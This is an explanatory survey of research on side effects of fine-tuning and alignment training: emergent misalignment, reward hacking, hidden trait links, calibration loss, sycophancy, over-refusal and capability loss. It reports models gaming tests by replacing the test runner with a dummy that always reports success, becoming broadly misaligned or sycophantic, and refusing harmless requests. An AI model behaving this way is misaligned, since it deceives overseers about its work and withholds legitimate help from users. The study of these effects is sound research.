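Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misalignment limited to the training domain. They identified a direction in the model's activations for each. The general direction reached a lower loss and was more stable, meaning that small disturbances to it did less damage to performance on the training data. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already built most of what it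 needed. A model trained on many novels and news stories has some representation of a malicious character. Fine-tuning can strengthen that representation, but to learn the narrow version, the model must also learn to limit the misalignment to the training domain.

An invented example with two weights shows how this preference arises. Let $g$ be a weight for general malice and $n$ a weight for malice in code only. Let $h$ be how harmful the model is in code and $o$ how harmful it is elsewhere:

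$$h = 3g + n, \qquad o = 3g$$

The factor 3 represents the head start that pretraining gives to general malice. Training minimises $\tfrac12(h-1)^2$, which pushes $h$ towards 1 and has no term for $o$. The gradient is $3(h-1)$ for $g$ and $(h-1)$ for $n$, so if both start at zero, $g$ grows three times as fast. Training ends at $g=0.3$ and $n=0.1$. The model has then learned its task perfectly, but $o$ is 0.9, so nearly all of the harm has spread. The narrow solution, $g=0$ and $n=1$, fits equally well but requires a change in the weights about three times as large.

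Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}o^2$ for changing behaviour outside code makes the narrow solution the only one with zero total loss, however small $\lambda$ is. A penalty on divergence from the original model works in roughly this way, and Soligo and colleagues obtained the narrow solution by adding one. However, Kaczér and colleagues report, citing the same work, that a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. A possible explanation, based on the toy model, is that whatever part of the task is still unlearned when the penalty is removed will be learned mostly through $g$.

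This account also fits the control in which users asked for insecure code. Those answers don't suggest a malicious assistant, so strengthening a malicious character would do little to help the model predict them.

Zhang and colleagues offer some independent support. They varied the learning schedule on one narrow task, hoping to reach a different solution, and found no strong run that behaved better outside that task at the same or lower training loss.

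A rival explanation is that fine-tuning weakens earlier alignment training. This may partly explain the effect, since harmless fine-tuning also causes a little misalignment. But it can't be the full explanation, because Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a pretrained model that had no alignment training.

### Preventing it during training

#### Early stopping

If a model learns its task before it becomes misaligned elsewhere, developers can stop training in between. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout training and looked for the last one at which the model copy trained on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, these checkpoints had learned 93% of the task on average. Five had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 87% and 75%.

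Betley and colleagues had been more doubtful. In their runs on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the copies trained on insecure code began to show more misalignment than those trained on secure code after about 40 steps, while skill at the task was still improving. The two results are compatible if the gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned varies from model to model, as it does even among the seven runs.

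Calling these checkpoints "safe" also overstates the evidence. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially when the judge is noisy, and here two AI judges agreed only moderately on a sample of the scores. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

Early stopping fails when the side effect is closely related to the task. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 did worse on the 240 sentences, some of which are about harm and safety. The decline came early, and no checkpoint avoided it while keeping 90% of the task performance. This is a problem for alignment training because its most likely side effects are often closely related to the behavior it targets, as over-refusal is to refusal.

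Some fine-tuning services return only the finished model, so their customers can't choose a checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein instead fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

#### Penalties and added data

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences that a company could build into its fine-tuning service. One discouraged divergence from the original model, with a penalty similar to the one used to train InstructGPT. Another added ordinary question-and-answer examples, equal to 5% of the size of the training data. They chose examples that a set of misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did, since these most strongly counteract a malicious character. They left out refusals because including them had made the trained model less coherent.

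The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then the percentage for questions on the training subject. The second percentage shows whether the model still learned its task, which matters to a customer who wants, for example, realistic bad advice for testing medical students.

| Training data | No defence | Divergence penalty | Selected examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
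| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the pattern holds across all four datasets. The penalty removed most of the broad misalignment but also much of the intended learning. The lost learning is unsurprising, because Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the training examples, where the model is supposed to change. The added examples removed at least as much misalignment without impairing the intended learning.

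The defences also have side effects. With the penalty, the model could not learn to simplify expressions in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings, scoring 0% on the first level of this task, compared with 30% without the penalty. But the penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew. A third defence adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training so that the weights do not have to shift in that direction. It worked well on the bad-advice data, but in a reinforcement learning run on mathematics, accuracy ended at 66% or lower, depending on the strength of the direction, compared with 91% for ordinary training.

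### Cases closer to alignment training

These experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects, but their data were harmful by design. Developers don't try to align models by teaching them to sabotage code, and well-meant training might not have the same effects. Three lines of work come closer to what developers do.

#### Removing refusals in one subject

A company building a medical or security assistant may want a model that refuses less in that one field. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, did this without any harmful examples. They collected a model's own refusals in one subject and trained the model to make them less likely, by minimising

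$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

averaged over the refusals. Here $r$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a refusal, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls towards zero as a refusal becomes rarer than it was, so the training pushes less and less once the refusal has gone.

The table gives refusal rates in percent for Mistral-7B, one of the paper's two models. In the paper, "Safety" means a general class of dangerous requests.

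| Subject of the request | Original | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, others rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |

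Removing safety refusals affected almost everything, but general knowledge fell by only about one point, so a capability benchmark would not have detected the damage. Safety is a broad subject, so the cybersecurity column is a better test of narrow training. In that column, the damage was mostly confined to safety, where refusals fell by 30 points. They fell by only 7 points in the other model, Qwen.

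For the last column, Mushtaq and colleagues had the model rehearse refusals in the other subjects during the same training. This restored refusals fully in cybersecurity but only partly in bias. They call the spread emergent misalignment, which uses the term loosely. Refusing too little differs from recommending a hitman unprompted, and Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do the first did not produce the second. The spread is still an off-target effect, and a company adjusting its model's refusals could easily cause it.

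#### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by editing the tests meant to check a program. Developers don't intend it, but reinforcement learning rewards it whenever it works. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that learned to do this in the company's production coding environments. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, summarises the result as strong and consistent misalignment in every evaluation, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training to do the unwanted thing so that doing it no longer implies bad character.

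This setup is much closer to ordinary development than the insecure-code experiment, though the hacking was not entirely accidental. MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained the model on documents describing the hacks, because Claude rarely found them on its own. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on open models, the models hacked reliably but became misaligned in only some runs.

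Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning alone, without the documents, on coding tasks with a wide variety of flaws. Both models learned to cheat habitually. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet its answers to Betley and colleagues' questions stayed normal. Both models also scored close to zero on six tests of misaligned behaviour from the Anthropic work, except for one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before this training too.

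Both models do become misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. They think the documents in the earlier work may have linked reward hacking to a malicious character before training began. They also say their own training may have been too weak or too short. Reward hacking can therefore lead to broad misalignment, but it doesn't always, and nobody has yet identified what determines when it does.

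#### Consistency training

Consistency training is a form of alignment training. According to *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), its purpose is to make models ignore irrelevant cues, such as a user's mistaken opinion or a trick phrase that gets past the safeguards. Developers take a clean prompt and a copy with the cue added. The bias-augmented version trains the model to answer the copy the same way it answered the clean prompt. The activation version trains it to have similar activations on both prompts. Both versions take little work because nobody has to write example answers.

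Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods, in 602 runs. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often the fault appeared for the two methods just described. Each figure covers 20 runs.

| Fault | Activation version | Bias-augmented version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
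| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on misleading clues | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced two of the faults but raised average sycophancy, which they were also meant to reduce. For the bias-augmented version, the direction of the change in sycophancy varied too much between runs to be sure of the increase. Across all the methods, only a quarter of the runs on sycophantic models made them less sycophantic.

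Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with the earlier work to how the model behaved before training. A consistency method trains the model to copy its own behaviour on clean prompts, so it spreads whatever the model already does there, whether that is good behaviour or flattery. This explanation is plausible but not fully satisfying, because the clean prompt in their printed example asks for a calculation and contains no opinion to agree with. They also suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a uniform habit of praise and agreement, whereas reward hacks take many forms and are disrupted by training for consistency.

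Control models, retrained on their own most likely answers without selection for consistency, also showed less reward hacking, but their sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points). Retraining on the model's own text may therefore account for much of that reduction, while selecting or revising answers seems to have increased sycophancy.

For most companies the immediate risk is modest. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained but was flat (−0.2) in versions that had already learned to follow instructions. More surprisingly, average compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. Any further fine-tuning might have had the same effect, but the increase matters to developers who use consistency training to make models resist jailbreaks.

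### Faults that stay hidden until later training

A good enough test at the end of training would find the fault in all these cases. Experiments by Hahm and colleagues, in which one trait of a fictional character brought out another, show that testing at the end of training is not always enough.

The three characters were Ducky, a rubber-duck explainer that discourages human friendships; Acaciawl, which loves owls and acacia trees; and Quanquer, which studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. For each character, an AI model wrote 1,000 documents in styles such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and stories. Hahm and colleagues mixed these documents with ordinary web text and trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, to predict the mixed text, as in pretraining.

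The second stage used 1,000 questions with answers that showed only the first trait, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal. Neither stage alone produced the second trait, but together they produced it in 23% to 93% of answers. A model that had learned only to express interest in quantum mechanics began to describe its goal as subjugating humanity.

Further experiments make the effect look harder to catch:

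- **It is selective.** When the second stage taught Qwen a similar but different trait, such as a love of cats or an interest in chemistry, the hidden trait appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after the matching trait. A tester who tried the wrong fine-tuning would probably miss it.
- **It chains.** Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned ducks and whisky together. For the other two characters, the third trait reached 71% and 100%.
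- **It doesn't need further training.** A system prompt that asked for the first trait brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers.

Unlearning the second trait before the later training kept that trait at 0%. The unlearning used the same loss that Mushtaq and colleagues applied to refusals, and it only helps a developer who already knows which trait to remove.

The documents were much more insistent than normal text would be. For example, the instructions for Acaciawl said that anything without an owl as its favourite animal has no preference among trees, which is close to teaching the model a rule. In real pretraining data, links between traits would be looser and would compete with a vast amount of other text. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the effect survives there. But they have shown that a model can carry such a link without any sign of it in its behaviour, so a single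 clean test is less convincing.

### When to test

A developer who tests only the finished model can find a fault but not when it began, and so can't go back to a version without it. Testing several checkpoints solves this and takes little work, since Schreiber and Goldstein's 240 sentences need only 720 short answers per checkpoint. The target measure doesn't show when misalignment starts, because in most of their misaligned runs it was already near its final value at that point. Adding just one other measure isn't enough either, since truthfulness and general alignment both declined in only five of the 15 runs where at least one of them did.

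A model needs testing again after any later training, even if the training data look harmless. A developer who releases a model for others to fine-tune could first try a few common kinds of fine-tuning and test the results. Nobody can try every kind, and given the selectivity that Hahm and colleagues found, a few trials could easily miss a link. Searching for links with system prompts takes less work, since a developer can ask the model to adopt hundreds of different styles and interests and see what else changes.

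The developer still has to recognise the fault when it appears. A fixed list of tests would include sycophancy and deception, but hardly anyone would think to check whether a cheerful science tutor recommends whisky. To find a fault like that, the developer needs an open-ended comparison of the model's answers before and after training, such as the one Pope and colleagues automated.

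## Changes in calibration, agreement with users, refusal and capability

Alignment training can worsen a model's calibration, make it agree with users too readily, make it worse at judging what to refuse, and reduce its capability. Researchers have measured each of these side effects in several models. They are easier to test for than odder ones, such as a science tutor recommending whisky.

### Calibration and abstention

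A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In most of the studies below, confidence means the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, which users normally don't see. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compute

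$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It is 90% confident in ten answers and 60% confident in the other ten, and it gets six right in each group. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.3 in the first bin and by zero in the second, so the ECE is $\tfrac12(0.3) + \tfrac12(0) = 0.15$. A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. If the model were 60% confident in all 20 answers, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help identify the eight wrong answers.

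OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early and well-known example of post-training (everything that follows pretraining, including RLHF) making calibration worse. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less well afterwards. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions of a set of professional and academic exams, so exam scores alone would not have revealed the change in calibration.

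In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the change by putting 22,267 factual questions to five open pretrained models and to the versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. In the table below, a confident error is a wrong answer whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

| Model | Accuracy (%), pretrained / aligned | ECE, pretrained / aligned | Confident errors, pretrained / aligned |
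|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3 / 41.6 | 0.097 / 0.378 | 97 / 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 / 37.9 | 0.042 / 0.400 | 50 / 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3 / 45.6 | 0.018 / 0.262 | 38 / 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7 / 47.6 | 0.017 / 0.264 | 56 / 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0 / 43.4 | 0.066 / 0.371 | 104 / 2,061 |

Calibration worsened in all five, and confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. These are the most troublesome errors, because a system that sends only uncertain answers to a person for checking won't catch them.

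The comparison is not quite fair, since the pretrained models saw a few worked examples while the aligned ones saw a chat format. Huang and colleagues therefore ran three models again and also gave the aligned versions the plain prompt. This cut the aligned models' confident errors from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, from 637 to 108 in LLaMA-3-8B and from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B. The pretrained versions made 63, 18 and 92. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence. By a simple count of the extra errors, that is barely true for Mistral and false for the other two, where the chat format accounts for more than half. But on the same prompts, the aligned models still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones, which the format can't explain. The exact ratios are unreliable because they divide by such small numbers.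 With the aligned model in its chat format, Qwen3-8B's ratio was 35 in the first run and 10 in the second.

#### Why preference training produces overconfidence

Preference optimisation probably causes much of the miscalibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three models from one lineage. The pretrained model and the copy with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the copy also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which was significantly miscalibrated.

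The loss functions suggest why. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 70% of texts continue in a certain way, the model does best by giving that continuation a probability of 70%. DPO's loss has no such resting point. For one pair of answers it is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. When $\beta\Delta$ is 0, 2 and 4, the loss is about 0.69, 0.13 and 0.02. It never reaches zero, so widening the gap always helps a little, even on a question where the model has no idea which answer is right.

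If this is correct, longer preference training should do more damage. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for ten passes over the preference data. ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth, and confident errors rose from 1,630 to a peak of 2,409. The first pass added only 15 confident errors, so the harm came from the later passes. Qwen3-8B showed no such runaway growth. A modified loss that caps the gap kept Mistral's confident errors roughly level, but ECE still rose to 0.363.

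*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check confirms its answer, also makes models more overconfident in mathematics. However, the base models in that study already had an ECE above 0.3 on competition problems, so base models are not always well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens* suggests this is because a model is calibrated when it can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers are likely to be distributed, and it often can't do so on problems that need step-by-step reasoning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points to another cause, which is that instruction-trained models are overconfident when they assess their own answers.

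Developers can restore some of the calibration lost in post-training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a small pretrained model as a guide to how confident a larger, post-trained one should be. This cut GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 21.2% to 7.0% without any labelled answers. The method helps developers whose software uses the model's probabilities, but not users who see only confidently worded text.

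#### More uniform answers

Another way to detect uncertainty is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Liu (2026) found in *The Alignment Tax* that alignment can make this method useless. Liu sampled ten answers to each question in a set about common misconceptions. The pretrained Qwen3-14B gave essentially the same answer all ten times on 1.0% of the questions, and the aligned version did so on 28.5%. On such questions, the method detects no uncertainty even if the answer is wrong.

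Huang and colleagues found a similar loss. They tested a score based on this kind of disagreement using AUROC, the chance that the score rates a random right answer as more certain than a random wrong one. The score separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in pretrained models, with an AUROC of 0.78, but in instruction-trained models its AUROC was 0.51, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

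The size of the effect varies widely between models. The share of questions with ten matching answers was 5.5% for an aligned Llama model with 3 billion weights, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tülu 3, a Llama model with a different training recipe. Liu attributes the effect to DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning because the share in another Mistral-based model was 0% after pretraining, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. That small rise doesn't establish what caused the much larger one in Qwen, a different model. Liu limits the claim to sampling and cites evidence that instruction training can improve the confidence that models express in words.

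#### Declining to answer

Some questions have no good answer because they rest on a false premise, leave out something essential or concern things that nobody knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of such questions. Training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science, which it is meant to improve. Making models larger hardly helped.

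Reasoning training is not alignment training in the usual sense, but the likely cause applies to both. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, which is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8, and abstaining would be better. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but answer anyway, so they may still be able to recognise unsolvable questions. If so, teaching them to abstain should be easier than teaching them to recognise such questions from scratch.

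### Agreement with users

#### Training for warmth

The warmth experiment described in the first section is still the best-controlled demonstration that changing a model's manner can make it more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o write warmer versions of 3,667 answers from 1,617 real conversations. The five models made more mistakes on every test after training on these versions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, below the "10 to 30" in the paper's abstract.

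Much of this isn't sycophancy, because in these questions the user expressed no opinion to agree with. When the user added a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points, so the stated belief accounts for roughly four of the 11. The gap also varied with the user's mood, and was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, even with no belief stated, but only 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

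Ibrahim and colleagues also tested other explanations. Warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length left the effect at 7.0 points. The researchers ran the cold control on three of the five models, and the change in errors ranged from an increase of 3 points to a decrease of 13. Asking a model in its system prompt to be warm, without training it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

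#### How preference optimisation amplifies agreement

Warmth training works by imitation. Preference optimisation can raise agreement by a different route, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe mathematically. Take a prompt in which the user believes something false. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user, let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers before training, and let $r$ be the reward. The strength of the optimisation is $s$, the inverse of the $\beta$ in the RLHF formula. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{sr}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

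$$\frac{\text{Cov}\left(A,\,e^{sr}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{sr}\right]} \;\approx\; s\,p(1-p)\,\bigl(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\bigr)$$

where the approximation holds for small $s$ and the bars denote average rewards. Agreement rises if agreeing answers earn more on average, and falls if they earn less.

For example, suppose a model agrees 40% of the time, the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user, and $s$ is 0.5. The approximation gives a rise of $0.5 \times 0.24 \times 1 = 0.12$, to 52%. The exact result is 52.4%.

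Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, optimisation has little variation to amplify in a model that almost never or almost always agrees with a falsehood. Average rewards can also mislead when optimisation is strong. Suppose half the answers agree with a falsehood, and 90% of these earn 0 while the other 10% are charming enough to earn 5. Every correction earns 1. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.5, and at $s = 0.1$ agreement falls slightly to 49%. At $s = 1$ the charming answers become much more common and agreement rises to 85%, although a developer who compared only average rewards would have expected it to fall.

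The formula assumes that training reaches its ideal end point, which real training only approximates. In their experiments, though, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep agreement from increasing.

#### Which stage of training is responsible

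Preference optimisation can amplify agreement with users, but it may not be the main source of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had published a checkpoint from each training stage. The scores below are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. The "social" test counts behaviours such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct advice and accepting the user's framing.

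| Test | Model | Pretrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
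| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four were in OLMo. Supervised fine-tuning had much larger effects. In all three models, it raised the opinion and social scores, by up to 35 points, and lowered the score on the first test. A developer who used only the first test would conclude that supervised fine-tuning reduces sycophancy.

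OLMo's largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came in the final stage, after preference training, when its opinion score rose by 11.7 points. That stage used verifiable rewards, which have no obvious connection with anyone's opinions. This is one run of one model, but the increase is a possible side effect that the debate about preference data tends to overlook.

These results are compatible with the formula, because a model that already sides with the user 80% to 90% of the time leaves optimisation little room to increase agreement, and the reward may hardly favour agreement anyway. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for such a bias in three large sets of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the user was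 often right. A worrying exception was Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions and the margin was 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries, it was −2.3 points.

So the choice of preference data matters a good deal. Commercial developers may also use data very different from these sets, such as the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI suspected of contributing to the sycophancy that led it to roll back a GPT-4o update.

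#### Values that move agreement up or down

Many developers now use AI judges instead of human raters and give them written grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony. For each value, they had one set of instructions written to emphasise it and another to suppress it, and trained a small Llama model with each set. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed when they shouldn't have in 39.9% of cases with the value emphasised and 36.9% with it suppressed. With a neutral judge, the figure was 37.9%. Emphasising the value led to more of this agreement than suppressing it for all 20 values. The gap was widest, at 6 points, for supportiveness, whose instructions penalised answers that challenge the user.

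They then repeated the experiment with 20 randomly drawn values. Emphasising self-expression or context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising clinical precision or realistic expectations reduced it. Training on a value therefore does not generally produce flattery. In hindsight, the direction of each effect looks easy to guess from the instructions, since those for clinical precision penalise "reassuring generalities". Nobody seems to have tested whether people could guess the directions in advance.

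All these effects are small. Without any training, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. This is more than twice the average gap between emphasising and suppressing a value.

### Refusal

A model that refuses everything is useless, and one that refuses nothing is dangerous, so the overall refusal rate says little about its judgement. Youden's $J$ is more informative:

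$$J = P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{risky request}) - P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{harmless request})$$

On a test with equal numbers of risky and harmless requests, a model that refuses 90% of the risky ones and 10% of the harmless ones refuses 50% overall, as does a model that refuses half of each. The first model has a $J$ of 0.8 and the second has a $J$ of 0.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used this measure on requests about protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set differed only in their biological target, which was harmless, borderline or "dual-use", meaning useful for both research and weapons. They asked 19 models each question five times, and three AI judges classified the answers. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the best $J$, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

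The $J$ of Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, though it was no better at detecting dual-use requests, which means it refused many more harmless ones. To take invented figures, if a model kept refusing 80% of dual-use requests but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 20% to 59%, its $J$ would fall from 0.60 to 0.21. Someone looking only at the total number of refusals might mistake this change for an improvement in safety.

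This is an adverse event, but training may not have caused it. The same reason code appeared on 99.8% of the refusals that came through Anthropic's service. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the cause lies somewhere in the service, and not necessarily in the model's weights. A new filter in front of an unchanged model could produce the same numbers.

The labels are also debatable. Prompts count as dual-use if the target appears on an official list or is a toxin. One of these prompts is a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein might well be an antidote, so refusing to design it is not obviously right. A yes-or-no score also doesn't capture partial help. Nine of 18 leading models often hedged on dual-use requests and then helped anyway.

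Developers can reduce over-refusal when they measure it. When asked where to buy cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 responded with a lecture. *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes adding a reward for not refusing requests that were known to be safe. The later version gave a milder lecture and then listed some places to try.

#### Whether less sycophancy means more refusal

A less sycophantic model might also refuse harmful requests more firmly. Wang, Zou and Wu (*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, 2026) tested this on three Qwen models. They trained the models on flattering answers and, during training only, added a direction associated with sycophancy to the activations. This is the same idea as the "evil" direction defence in the previous section.

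In the largest model, this reduced learned sycophancy by 62% compared with ordinary training on the same answers. Refusal of harmful requests rose by only 2.1% in relative terms, and in the smallest model it fell. Adding random directions sometimes improved refusal just as much.

The result was different when the harmful request came with pressure to comply. Ordinary training on flattering answers had substantially weakened refusal under pressure, and the added direction recovered about 95% of the loss in the largest model. Wang and colleagues picked the checkpoints that recovered best, so a new run might recover less. But the difference between plain and pressured requests makes sense, because a plain harmful request contains little to flatter or give in to. It also fits the warmth experiment, in which models became more sycophantic but kept refusing harmful requests at about the same rate.

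### Capability

The usual term for capability lost to safety training is "safety tax". *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If $J_r$ is a model's score on reasoning tasks (unrelated to Youden's $J$), $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards, the change is

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

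and the tax is the size of the drop when $\Delta_r$ is negative. The definition attributes the whole drop to safety training, although without a control arm some of it could be general drift.

*Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two sets of safety data. The set that made the model safer also reduced its capability more. The survey goes further and defines this loss of capability, the safety tax, as one that safety training "inevitably" causes.

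That is too strong, as several results from this section illustrate:

- GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exam questions was the same before and after post-training.
- Warmth training left scores for general knowledge and mathematics about where they were in four of the five models. The fifth and smallest, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
- DPO lowered a model's MMLU score from 62.7% to 61.8% in Huang and colleagues' experiments. With the ceiling on the gap, the score did not fall at all.

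More training can also reduce accuracy. In the ten-pass experiment on Mistral-7B, accuracy on factual questions fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 42.9% after the tenth, but it stayed at 47.6% in the version with the ceiling. The losses of 8 to 11 points in the earlier table of aligned models are harder to interpret, because the prompts changed along with the weights.

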